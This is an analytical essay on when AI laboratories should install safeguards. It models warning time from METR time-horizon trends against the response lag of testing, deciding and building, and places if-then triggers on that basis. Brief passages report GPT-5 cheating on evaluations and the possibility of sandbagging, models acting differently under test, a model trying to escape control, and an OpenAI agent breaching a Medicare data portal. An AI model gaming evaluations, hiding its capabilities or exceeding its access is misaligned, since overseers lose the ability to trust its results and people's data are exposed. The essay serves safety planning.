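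Not knowing the average warning time has the same effect as extra spread. Suppose an analyst thinks the average is equally likely to be 12 months or 36. The analyst should calculate F(R) for each possibility and average the results, rather than use 24 in the formula. For a lag of 4.5 months, this gives a waiting cost of 1.15, which favours acting now, while using 24 gives 0.94, which wrongly favours waiting.

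### Investments that take time to build

Economists studying business investment have also reached conflicting answers about how construction time affects the decision to wait. In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, a 1985 working paper published as an article in 1987, Majd and Pindyck found that construction time makes firms more reluctant to invest. In their main example, a factory costs $6 million and the firm can spend at most $1 million a year, so construction takes at least six years. The factory earns nothing until it is complete, and the firm can stop and restart work at no extra cost.

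With an interest rate of 2%, a payout rate of 6% and a volatility of 20%, the firm should start only when a finished factory would be worth about $11 million today, roughly twice the present value of the spending. If the firm could build instantly, the threshold would be $8.6 million. Construction time raises the threshold mainly because the firm gives up six years of earnings before the factory opens. Greater uncertainty raises it much further, to $24.5 million at a volatility of 40%.

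Majd and Pindyck's model gives the opposite result from the act-now test because a factory finished late still earns for the rest of its life, while a late safeguard against a single catastrophe may have nothing left to protect. The model is therefore a better guide to precautions against continuing harms. A filter against online scams that arrives six months late misses six months of scams and then works as planned, so a long construction time makes it only a slightly worse investment.

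The firm in their model can stop at any stage, so each payment buys the option to make the next one. This feature does carry over to catastrophes. A laboratory that starts building a safeguard can abandon it if the evidence becomes reassuring, so it doesn't risk the whole cost at the start. It may also learn things by building that it could not learn by waiting. Crouzet and Eberly use the example of a drug company, which can't find out whether a drug works until it runs the trials. They show that when investing reveals what a project is worth, more uncertainty can lead to more investment. Similarly, engineers who build a filter find out whether it catches dangerous requests and how many harmless ones it blocks.

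Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) studied a problem closer to the laboratory's. In their model, a firm sells a product whose price moves at random, and any new plant takes a fixed time to start producing. If the price jumps while the firm has nothing under construction, it loses sales until it can build. If the firm has already started building and the price falls, it can abandon the finished plant to limit its loss. Starting early therefore protects the firm against having too little time to build. Uncertainty makes this protection more valuable, so it can lead the firm to invest sooner.

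The original numbers exaggerated the effect. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, found that Bar-Ilan and Strange had confused the yearly volatility of the price with its standard deviation over the whole construction period, an error that affected all their numerical results. Sødal recalculated them for a plant with a six-year lag. With no uncertainty, the firm should invest at a price of 1.025, where 1 is the cost of producing a unit. At a volatility of about 32%, it should wait for a price of 1.59 without the lag, but only 1.11 with it. The lag therefore removes most of the usual reason to wait.

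Sødal also confirmed that greater uncertainty can bring investment forward. With the six-year lag, raising the volatility from about 14% to about 71% lowers the investment price from 1.15 to 1.03. But in these corrected results the price never falls below its level under certainty, whereas Bar-Ilan and Strange had reported that it could. For that to happen at the moderate volatility they used, the lag would have to be more than 12 years, which Sødal considers unlikely for such a cheap plant. Al-Foraih, Johnson and Duck (2014), in *Investment Lags*, solved the same model by a different numerical method and got results very close to figures that Sødal published later.

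Other work suggests that the length of the lag determines which effect is stronger. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, modelled an electricity company that faces uncertain demand and pays a penalty for every unit it fails to supply. Like a laboratory, the company spends money to avoid being unprepared. Uncertainty leads it to invest later when a plant takes one year to build. When a plant takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect, and for plausible numbers it leads the company to invest slightly earlier. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, altered Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that it could be solved exactly. In this version, uncertainty always discourages investment if the lag is short, but if the lag is long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment and a great deal discourages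 it.

These models support the claim that a long response lag weakens the case for waiting, but they don't show that uncertainty always calls for early action. The lags in the models run to many years, while a laboratory's are usually months. But a lag's importance depends on how much conditions can change during it, and AI systems change far more in six months than the electricity market does.

### The hurricane comparison

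Officials who prepare for hurricanes face a similar decision several times a year, and researchers have studied it with far better data than anyone has about AI. They can protect a port or city now, at a high cost, or wait for a better forecast and risk running out of time. The traditional rule is to prepare if the cost is less than the probability of a strike multiplied by the loss it would cause without protection. Regnier and Harr, in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, proposed that the alternative to protecting now should be waiting, rather than not protecting at all. The decision-maker can reconsider every six hours, but preparation becomes more expensive as the storm gets closer.

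Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, tested this approach for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas. They used the tracks of 538 Atlantic storms between 1950 and 2002 to estimate how storms move. They set the cost of preparing in good time at a tenth of the loss it would prevent, and let that cost rise towards the full loss as the remaining time fell to zero. They then worked backwards from the coast, calculating at each point whether it was cheaper to prepare immediately or wait six more hours. Lederer (2008), in *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability*, describes their method in detail.

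A rule that takes future forecasts into account reduced expected costs by up to 8% compared with reapplying the traditional rule at each decision point. The savings were largest when preparation took between 24 and 60 hours, because that far ahead of a storm, a few more hours often bring valuable information. In 10,000 simulated storms, the new rule cut false alarms by about a quarter, but slightly more storms struck unprepared targets. So waiting saved a modest amount, even with forecasts that improved every six hours.

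Long lags also force officials to accept many false alarms. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* estimates that, with typical evacuation times, officials who allowed no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes would find that at least 76% of their evacuations were false alarms, and more than 90% in some places. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, found that in some regions where officials must decide 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six-hour cut in that time can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. An organisation that responds faster can therefore wait for better evidence without accepting more danger.

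Waiting is easier to justify for hurricanes than for AI. Satellites can see a hurricane days before it arrives, so a complete surprise is unlikely. A storm's position also sets a minimum time before it can reach the coast, whereas the exponential distribution in the act-now test allows for a warning of only one day. Officials learn afterwards whether the storm struck, so they can check and improve their forecasts. A laboratory that installs safeguards early may never learn whether it needed them, as the inconclusive trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates. If waiting saves only 8% even for hurricanes, a laboratory should doubt any plan that depends on large savings from waiting for a well-timed sign.

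In another respect, early action is better value for the laboratory than for a city, because the laboratory can reuse much of its filter and security system for its next model, while the city has to pay for a new evacuation each time a storm approaches.

### What the test leaves out

The test assumes that acting now removes all the harm. Engineers who build a safeguard before anyone has seen the danger may build the wrong one. Suppose the early precaution prevents only 90% of the expected harm, while an emergency response designed after the sign would prevent all of it. Acting now then costs 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.5, and the laboratory with a six-month lag should wait after all. With that lag, acting early is better only if the precaution prevents more than about 96% of the harm. This calculation slightly understates the value of acting early, because a laboratory with a partial safeguard could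 still improve it when the sign appears, but an early precaution still needs to work well.

Nobody knows p to the nearest percentage point, but the laboratory can work out the probability at which its decision would change, which is about 4.2% for a six-month lag and 7.4% for a three-month lag. If everyone at the laboratory thinks the probability is above 10%, they can act without agreeing on a figure. If their estimates range from 1% to 20%, the test doesn't settle the decision, but it shows which disagreement is worth resolving. An individual who thinks 1% and 9% are equally likely can use 5%, because the expected cost of waiting is proportional to p.

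This shortcut assumes that people can estimate the probability of the danger, at least roughly. Delaney studies investors who can't do this and who dislike not knowing the odds. Delaney argues that economists have largely neglected the delay between investing and receiving the returns, and that this delay can have an important effect on when such investors should act.

The test also gives a cost in five years the same weight as a cost today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, waiting with a six-month lag is better than acting now if the costs of waiting are more than about 3.4 years away. A laboratory that expects the danger to be this distant can also run the test again next year, which is another reason to wait. And if the precaution has large running costs, acting now means paying them for several years before the precaution does any good. The test is therefore most useful for dangers that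 could arrive with the next model or two.

### Very large harms

Suppose D is 1,000,000 instead of 100, as it might be if the harm were human extinction. The break-even lag in the original example then falls from 4.9 months to about 19 minutes. No organisation can respond that quickly, so the laboratory should always act now. With a three-month lag, a precaution costing 1 is worth taking even if the danger has only a 1 in 118,000 chance of being real. Critics worry that this arithmetic can justify any precaution, however speculative the danger, if someone can name a large enough harm. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over his wallet.

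One reply is that p and D have to describe the same event. A person who raises D from 100 to 1,000,000 is describing a much more extreme outcome, which is normally much less likely. Suppose only one in 10,000 of the real dangers in the example would lead to extinction. Extinction then has a probability of 0.0005% and adds 5 to the expected harm, as much as the ordinary version of the danger. The analyst should list outcomes of different sizes, each with its own probability and some evidence for it.

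Precautions can also increase the chance of a catastrophe. A laboratory that delays its model may give the lead to a less careful competitor, or hold back a tool that would have helped people defend themselves. Suppose a delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points directly but raises it by 0.7 points through a competitor. The delay is then a mistake because it raises the chance by 0.1 points overall, and a larger D makes the mistake worse. When both choices risk the same harm, the analyst has to estimate which one makes it less likely, and knowing the size of D doesn't help with that.

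A laboratory also has limited money and staff, so it can't take every precaution and has to rank them. If one precaution lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points and another of equal cost lowers it by 0.01 points, the first is fifty times better whatever the value of D. This is probably the most practical reply, because people who disagree about the value of the future can still agree on the ranking. But the ranking doesn't tell them how much to spend in total. The critics have a point there, because multiplying a one-in-a-million probability by D isn't enough to justify heavy spending.

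The worry has much less force when the probabilities are not tiny. In the example with a three-month lag, a laboratory that waits has about a 0.6% chance of facing a real danger unprotected. People routinely insure their homes against less likely losses. The case for acting early also doesn't depend on an astronomical harm. With the same lag, acting now is better once the harm reaches about 155 times the cost of the precaution.

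## Estimating warning time and response lag

To use the act-now test, a laboratory has to estimate its warning time and response lag. It can measure most of the lag from its own records. Warning time is much harder to estimate, but the laboratory can calculate a rough figure from how fast AI systems are improving.

### How fast AI systems improve

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself usually needs much less time.

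METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. It gives each task to the model six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date to get the trend.

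In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forum post by ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, by November 2026. Public models had by then reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. As a rough check, growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months implies one doubling every 4.2 months, though METR used different tasks at the two dates.

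The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon of any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend itself could also be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most capable people, as it may have done. Their speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are, so the true pace would be faster than METR reports.

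Most of the difficulty in measuring time horizons comes from long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It later warned that this set could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

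### From a capability gap to months

Suppose a laboratory sets its trigger at one horizon and believes that the danger begins at a horizon eight times as long. Eight is 2 × 2 × 2, so the gap is three doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the laboratory has 10.8 months of warning. At seven months per doubling, it would have had 21. In general, if G is the ratio between the danger level and the trigger, and T is the doubling time, then

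W = T × log₂ G

| Gap between trigger and danger level | Doublings | Warning at 3.6 months per doubling | Warning at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 4 times | 2 | 7.2 months | 14 months |
| 8 times | 3 | 10.8 months | 21 months |
| 16 times | 4 | 14.4 months | 28 months |

A laboratory that chose an eightfold gap in early 2025 and has not reviewed it since now has about ten months less warning than it had then.

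The formula makes the answer look more precise than it is, because the laboratory has to know its current model's time horizon, which is hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months at the new pace, which is longer than the 10.8-month warning.

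Some errors cancel out. If the trigger and the danger level are both measured in horizons, and every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the ratio between them stays the same. But if the laboratory measures only the trigger in horizons and takes the danger level from another source, such as the opinion of security experts, the same error adds or removes 4.3 months of warning time.

The formula also assumes that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that this isn't true for short tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty increases more evenly. The conversion is therefore more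 reliable for today's long horizons than for the short ones of a few years ago, at least up to the longest tasks in Fithian's data.

The pace may also change during the warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the difference. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

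Opinions differ on whether this will continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back. A laboratory can test how much its plan depends on a steady pace. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, three doublings take 8.8 months (3.6 + 2.9 + 2.3) instead of 10.8.

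### Where the software trend may mislead

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the result. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers automatically, so progress on them may be unusually fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures that mainly cover programming and mathematics, and cautions that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

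Models are weaker at work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

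*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger criticism by comparing published trends with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Extending METR's trend with a general index of AI capability gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September 2026. This was 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on real work. The comparison uses a success rate of 80% rather than the usual 50%, and the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction rather than a measurement. But if a danger requires long, messy work, Naam's figures suggest it is further away than the software trend implies.

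Whether an 80% success rate matters depends on the danger. An attacker breaking into a computer network can try repeatedly. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, so the danger may begin well before the model reaches the 50% horizon. A model trying to escape its developer's control might get only one chance before someone notices, so it would need to be much more reliable.

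The average can also hide a model's strength at particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that it always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model is especially good at the dangerous task, the danger can arrive long before the horizon reaches that task's length.

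For biological weapons, the link to software is weaker still. A novice has to handle cells and equipment as well as understand instructions. The trial by Hong and colleagues tested models that could already write a good deal of working code, and found no clear benefit on the core sequence of tasks. Loss of control depends partly on a model's software skills, which it might need to get around security, but also on whether it tries to do so and how closely people watch it. No particular task length marks the point at which models become dangerous.

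METR's studies of other subjects found similar exponential growth, but very different time horizons at any given date. A biosecurity team could therefore use biological tests to measure its own trigger and danger level, and take only the doubling time from software. It should calculate with doubling times of both 3.6 and seven months, since nobody has shown that the faster pace applies to biology.

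### Forecasts and sudden jumps

Cotra's post also shows how quickly a careful forecast can look wrong. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Less than two months later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which made the forecast look much too low. By November, the longest horizon METR reported for public models was 27 hours, close to the original prediction. This doesn't fully vindicate the January forecast, because the tasks had changed and developers had stronger unreleased models. But a much higher forecast made in March would also have looked doubtful by November.

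A sudden jump is a greater risk to a laboratory than a modest error in the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was 2.4 times as long. If the model that crosses a trigger makes a jump of the same size, its horizon could already be almost 2.4 times the trigger level when anyone first tests it. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would remove 4.5 months of the 10.8-month warning and leave about six months.

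Larger jumps are possible, but the evidence for them is thin. ryan_greenblatt had thought 2025 might bring very fast progress from bigger training runs, but wrote that August that no very large jumps had occurred. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suspects that METR's chart of Anthropic's models shows a substantial jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before. This is one person's fit, and much of the underlying data is missing. A jump and a steeper trend also look alike for the first few months, when the laboratory has to decide how much warning it has left.

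### Why signs come late or stay unclear

A model can have capabilities before any test finds them. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, through better prompts, tools or extra training. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. But if weak elicitation hides a single doubling, the laboratory loses 3.6 months of warning.

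METR's sample policy for developers, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, sets a high standard for ruling out a capability. The developer has to find a task that the capability would require, then show that the model fails it even after the effort a malicious actor with the full weights might make. This may include retraining the model to attempt harmful tasks.

Companies don't always test this way, as METR's policy director explained in a talk (Painter, 2025, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*). They may explore what a model can do without giving it tasks hard enough to make it fail, so the results don't establish an upper limit on its abilities. Hard tasks are also difficult to produce. METR once designed research tasks to take an expert eight hours, and models soon did about as well on them as people did in two hours.

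A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. When METR examined GPT-5 before its release, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately doing badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes deliberate failure as unlikely but reports many cases of the model cheating. Cheating raises a score and can cause a false alarm, while deliberate failure lowers it and can cause a missed signal. Reviewing the reasoning protects against both errors only if the reasoning reflects what the model is really doing. METR also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist about whether the results might be misleading, so its confidence depended partly on OpenAI's answers.

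Even a well-designed test can leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risk. Its models pass most of its quick tests, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because a model can answer questions about a virus without being able to help a novice build one. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

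At the new pace, horizons would more than quadruple during a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which took almost eight months. A careful study can still show what an older model could do, and a reassuring result would be some evidence about models of that strength, but the study can't serve as the trigger for precautions on the model a laboratory is about to release.

It can also be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Painter considers this threshold especially important because if AI systems can improve themselves, it becomes difficult to rule out any other dangerous capability.

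Anthropic shortens its own response time when it installs safeguards without waiting for proof that they are needed, as it did with Claude Opus 4. But it also reports that its internal uncertainty is a weak argument for other companies and governments to act, so they may take much longer to respond.

### What goes into the response lag

A laboratory can estimate its response lag by adding the time between tests to the time it takes to run a test, judge the result, decide what to do, and build the response. Past cases give some idea of how long each of these intervals lasts.

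**Between tests.** Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company completed a round three days late, then extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush the work of drawing out a model's full capabilities. Its current policy promises public Risk Reports every three to six months. METR's sample framework requires tests at least every six months, and whenever a developer trains a model with four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last one tested.

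The right interval between tests depends on how fast horizons grow. If they double every seven months, they grow about 1.8 times in six months. If they double every 3.6 months, they grow that much in three months and 3.2 times in six. Testing every six months today therefore leaves roughly as much progress unchecked between tests as yearly testing would have at the old seven-month pace.

A METR time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs could finish in about a day, but equipment fails, tasks need repairs, and staff must check whether the model cheated. METR doesn't test every model and sometimes publishes long after starting a measurement, so a laboratory should not rely on METR's published results as its only warning.

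**Judging and deciding** can be the longest step when the people who must respond are not the people who saw the sign. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that November that the Australian government had learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor, but in a more serious case the government would have lost about three months before it could begin to respond.

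Legislation is much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties it places on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California's legislators introduced a bill on advanced AI in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September, then signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. It took effect in January 2026, almost two years after the first bill. Even at the old pace, horizons would have grown more than a hundredfold in the time the AI Act's rules took to apply. A legislature that wants to act on 10.8 months' warning has to pass the law beforehand and let a regulator activate it.

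**Building.** Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards in the policy that took effect on September 19, 2023, and activated them in May 2025, about 20 months later. That gap overstates the construction time, because for much of it the company had no model that needed the safeguards. But it was already building the filters in October 2024, so the work took at least seven months. Anthropic planned four layers: checks on who gets special access, filters that work during a conversation, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for finding and fixing ways around the filters. It also planned many security measures to protect the model weights. The total lag depends on the necessary part that takes longest.

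Security can take longer to put in place than filters. RAND, a research institute, has defined levels of security for model weights, which many company policies use. Painter describes Security Level 3 as strong enough to deter non-state hacking groups. Level 4 should withstand the standard operations of the most capable cyber organisations, and Level 5 should withstand their highest-priority operations. Under METR's sample framework, a developer would need protection against most cybercriminals before its model can help with biological weapons, and against states' top-priority operations before its model can automate AI research.

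Anthropic installed its ASL-3 safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost. RAND, as Anthropic quotes it, considers Level 5 "currently not possible" and expects reaching it to require help from national security agencies. A company whose plan depends on Level 5 therefore has no construction time to include in its estimate of response lag, and no ordinary warning will be long enough.

Painter recounts a conversation with someone at a small company of about 30 people that might have to stop all research and put everyone to work on security. This would be expensive, but it would also stop the company's models from improving during that work. A laboratory with separate research and security teams may finish its protections sooner and still have less time to spare, because its models keep improving while it builds them.

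### A worked audit

Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory has an eightfold gap between its trigger level and its danger level. It tests every three months, takes one month to run the tests and one to decide, and needs four months to build the response. In the worst case, a model reaches the trigger level just after a test, and the next test is three months away.

| Step | Worst case (months) | Average case (months) |
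|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next test | 3 | 1.5 |
| Testing | 1 | 1 |
| Judging and deciding | 1 | 1 |
| Building | 4 | 4 |
| **Response lag** | **9** | **7.5** |
| **Left from a 10.8-month warning** | **1.8** | **3.3** |

At the old pace, this laboratory would have had 12 months to spare in the worst case. Now it has 1.8 months, and small changes can eliminate that margin. If the laboratory tested every six months, its response would be 1.2 months late. It would also be late if the doubling time fell below three months, or if the danger began at 5.6 times the trigger level instead of eight. If the laboratory waited for a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues before deciding, its response would be about six months late.

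The actual warning may be shorter than the estimated 10.8 months, so the laboratory should not conclude that it can safely wait just because its lag is nine months. If the average warning is 10.8 months and the standard deviation is half that, as in the middle column of the earlier table on warning times, there is about a 43% chance that the warning will be shorter than nine months. With the costs from that example, waiting makes sense only if this chance is below 18.4%, which requires a lag of about six months or less. With the wider exponential distribution, the lag would have to be below about 2.2 months.

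#### Which step to shorten

To get from nine months to six, the laboratory has to save three. The decision is the easiest step to shorten. If managers agree in advance on who decides and which results are enough to act on, they might need a week instead of a month. Reaching that agreement takes little more than a few meetings, but it would save less than a month.

Testing every month instead of every three months saves two months in the worst case. If a round of tests costs $250,000, the eight extra rounds a year cost $2 million, or $1 million for each month saved. Halving the construction time also saves two months, but if it costs $10 million, that is $5 million for each month saved. The laboratory should therefore start by shortening the decision and the test interval, which together save about 2.75 months. This reduces the lag to about 6.25 months, so the laboratory still has to save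 a little time on testing or building. The ranking would change if the laboratory already had most of the safeguard from an earlier model.

Testing more often can reduce warning time overall if it makes each test less thorough. When each round takes a month, a laboratory that tests monthly has no gap between rounds. If its staff then do worse elicitation and miss a single doubling, the laboratory loses 3.6 months of warning to cut two months of lag. It could instead run a quick screening test each month and give the full test only to models that do well on it. This works only if the screening test can still tell models apart. Anthropic's models already pass most of its quick biology tests, so if the screen were made from those, every model would go on to the full test.

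#### When delays come together

Adding up the time for each step also doesn't account for the chance that several run late for the same reason. Suppose testing, deciding and building each have a 20% chance of taking an extra month. The laboratory's 1.8-month margin covers one extra month but not two. If the delays are independent, the chance of a late response is about 10%. But an ambiguous test result could delay all three steps, since evaluators would repeat the test, managers would argue about it, and engineers would not know what to build. If the delays always occur together, the chance of a late response is 20%, even though the average delay is the same.

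A similar problem arises when a short warning and a slow response have the same cause. Suppose the warning is equally likely to be 7.8 or 13.8 months, and the lag is equally likely to be 7 or 11 months. The averages are still 10.8 and 9. The response is late only when the shorter warning coincides with the longer lag. That happens a quarter of the time if the two are unrelated, and half the time if they always occur together. A sudden jump in capability could cause both, because it shortens the warning and may also lengthen the lag by producing a danger that the existing safeguards were not designed for.

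A laboratory can find some of the delays between teams by rehearsing its response, from a simulated test result to a working safeguard, and timing the whole exercise. Separate estimates from the testing team, the managers and the engineers would miss the weeks when one group is waiting for another.

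## Placing the trigger

Once a laboratory knows how long its response takes, it can work out which test result should trigger that response. The result has to come well before the danger level. Karnofsky's 2024 paper on if-then commitments explains what these commitments should contain, but not how early the trigger should come.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

Karnofsky starts from the risk that an AI model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of them want to. A capable enough model would give that expertise to anyone with access to the model.

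He then defines the danger level, which he calls a "tripwire capability". In his example, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise.

A developer whose model can do this may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Until the developer can do both, it should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky expects this will probably mean pausing development when warning signs appear.

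Testing for the capability is difficult. The most direct test would be to ask untrained people to make a real weapon with the model's help, but nobody could do that responsibly. A trial with a harmless substitute, like the one by Hong and colleagues, is slow and expensive. Karnofsky also suggests having a human expert play a future AI system and answer novices' questions by chat. The transcripts would show where novices most need help, and testers could then put the same questions to a model.

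Practical tests are easier than the harmful act, so a model should usually pass them before it becomes dangerous. Karnofsky suggests using this gap as a buffer by starting the response when tests show that the tripwire is near.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed criteria for choosing tripwires. The threat should have a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. It should also be hard to protect against, because a developer can install a quick and cheap safeguard as soon as the risk seems plausible, without waiting for a trigger.

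He also wants each tripwire to come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For weapons advice, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If it succeeds, no practical test could still show that it is safe, and the developer should act as though it may be dangerous. But a limit eval makes a poor trigger, because a model that passes may already be dangerous. It is more useful for identifying easier tests that a dangerous model would have to pass first.

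### How far below the danger level

If a model's capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(R/d) during a response that takes R months. To finish in time, the laboratory has to start when capability is no higher than

2^(−R/d)

of the danger level. The nine-month response in the audit lasts 2.5 doublings at the current pace of 3.6 months each, so it has to start at 18% of the danger level. At the old pace of seven months, it could start at 41%.

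| Response lag | Doubling every 3 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 56% | 74% |
| 6 months | 25% | 31% | 55% |
| 9 months | 13% | 18% | 41% |
| 12 months | 6% | 10% | 30% |

If a danger begins at a time horizon of 200 hours, a laboratory with a nine-month lag should start its response at about 35 hours at the current pace. At the old pace, it could have waited until 82 hours. Public models with a 27-hour horizon would reach 35 hours in about six weeks at the current pace.

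A laboratory that set its trigger at 41% of the danger level in early 2025 may not notice the problem, since neither the trigger nor the danger level has moved. But models now take only 4.6 months to get from one to the other, so the protections would be ready 4.4 months late, when the model was already at 2.3 times the danger level.

The laboratory should therefore calculate its trigger from the fast end of its forecast. If it plans for 3.6 months per doubling and the true figure is seven, its protections are ready 8.5 months early, and it pays for them sooner than necessary. The opposite error leaves it facing the danger unprotected. The fast end may also be faster than today's pace. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the nine-month response has to start at about 12%.

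A laboratory can keep a trigger from going out of date by defining it in months. It could promise to start precautions when the fast end of its forecast puts the danger level within nine months, and recalculate the matching test score after every round of tests. This gives its forecasters a good deal of power, so the laboratory should publish its forecasting method in advance.

### Margins in the current frameworks

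None of the three leading American developers now publishes a numerical margin, although Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between tested models and the danger level. In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a normal year of progress multiplies effective compute by nine. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months, just enough for a nine-month response, but if progress is twice as fast, it lasts 4.9 months.

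Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer and admitting that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. By 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its baseline protections if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version, in effect since July 2026, has no numerical buffer either, though it says that earlier thresholds with milder protections may be sensible for automated research. Anthropic was right that nobody could defend the number six with confidence, but without a number, staff have to judge close to a launch how far the model is from the thresholds, and outsiders can't check whether the margin has shrunk.

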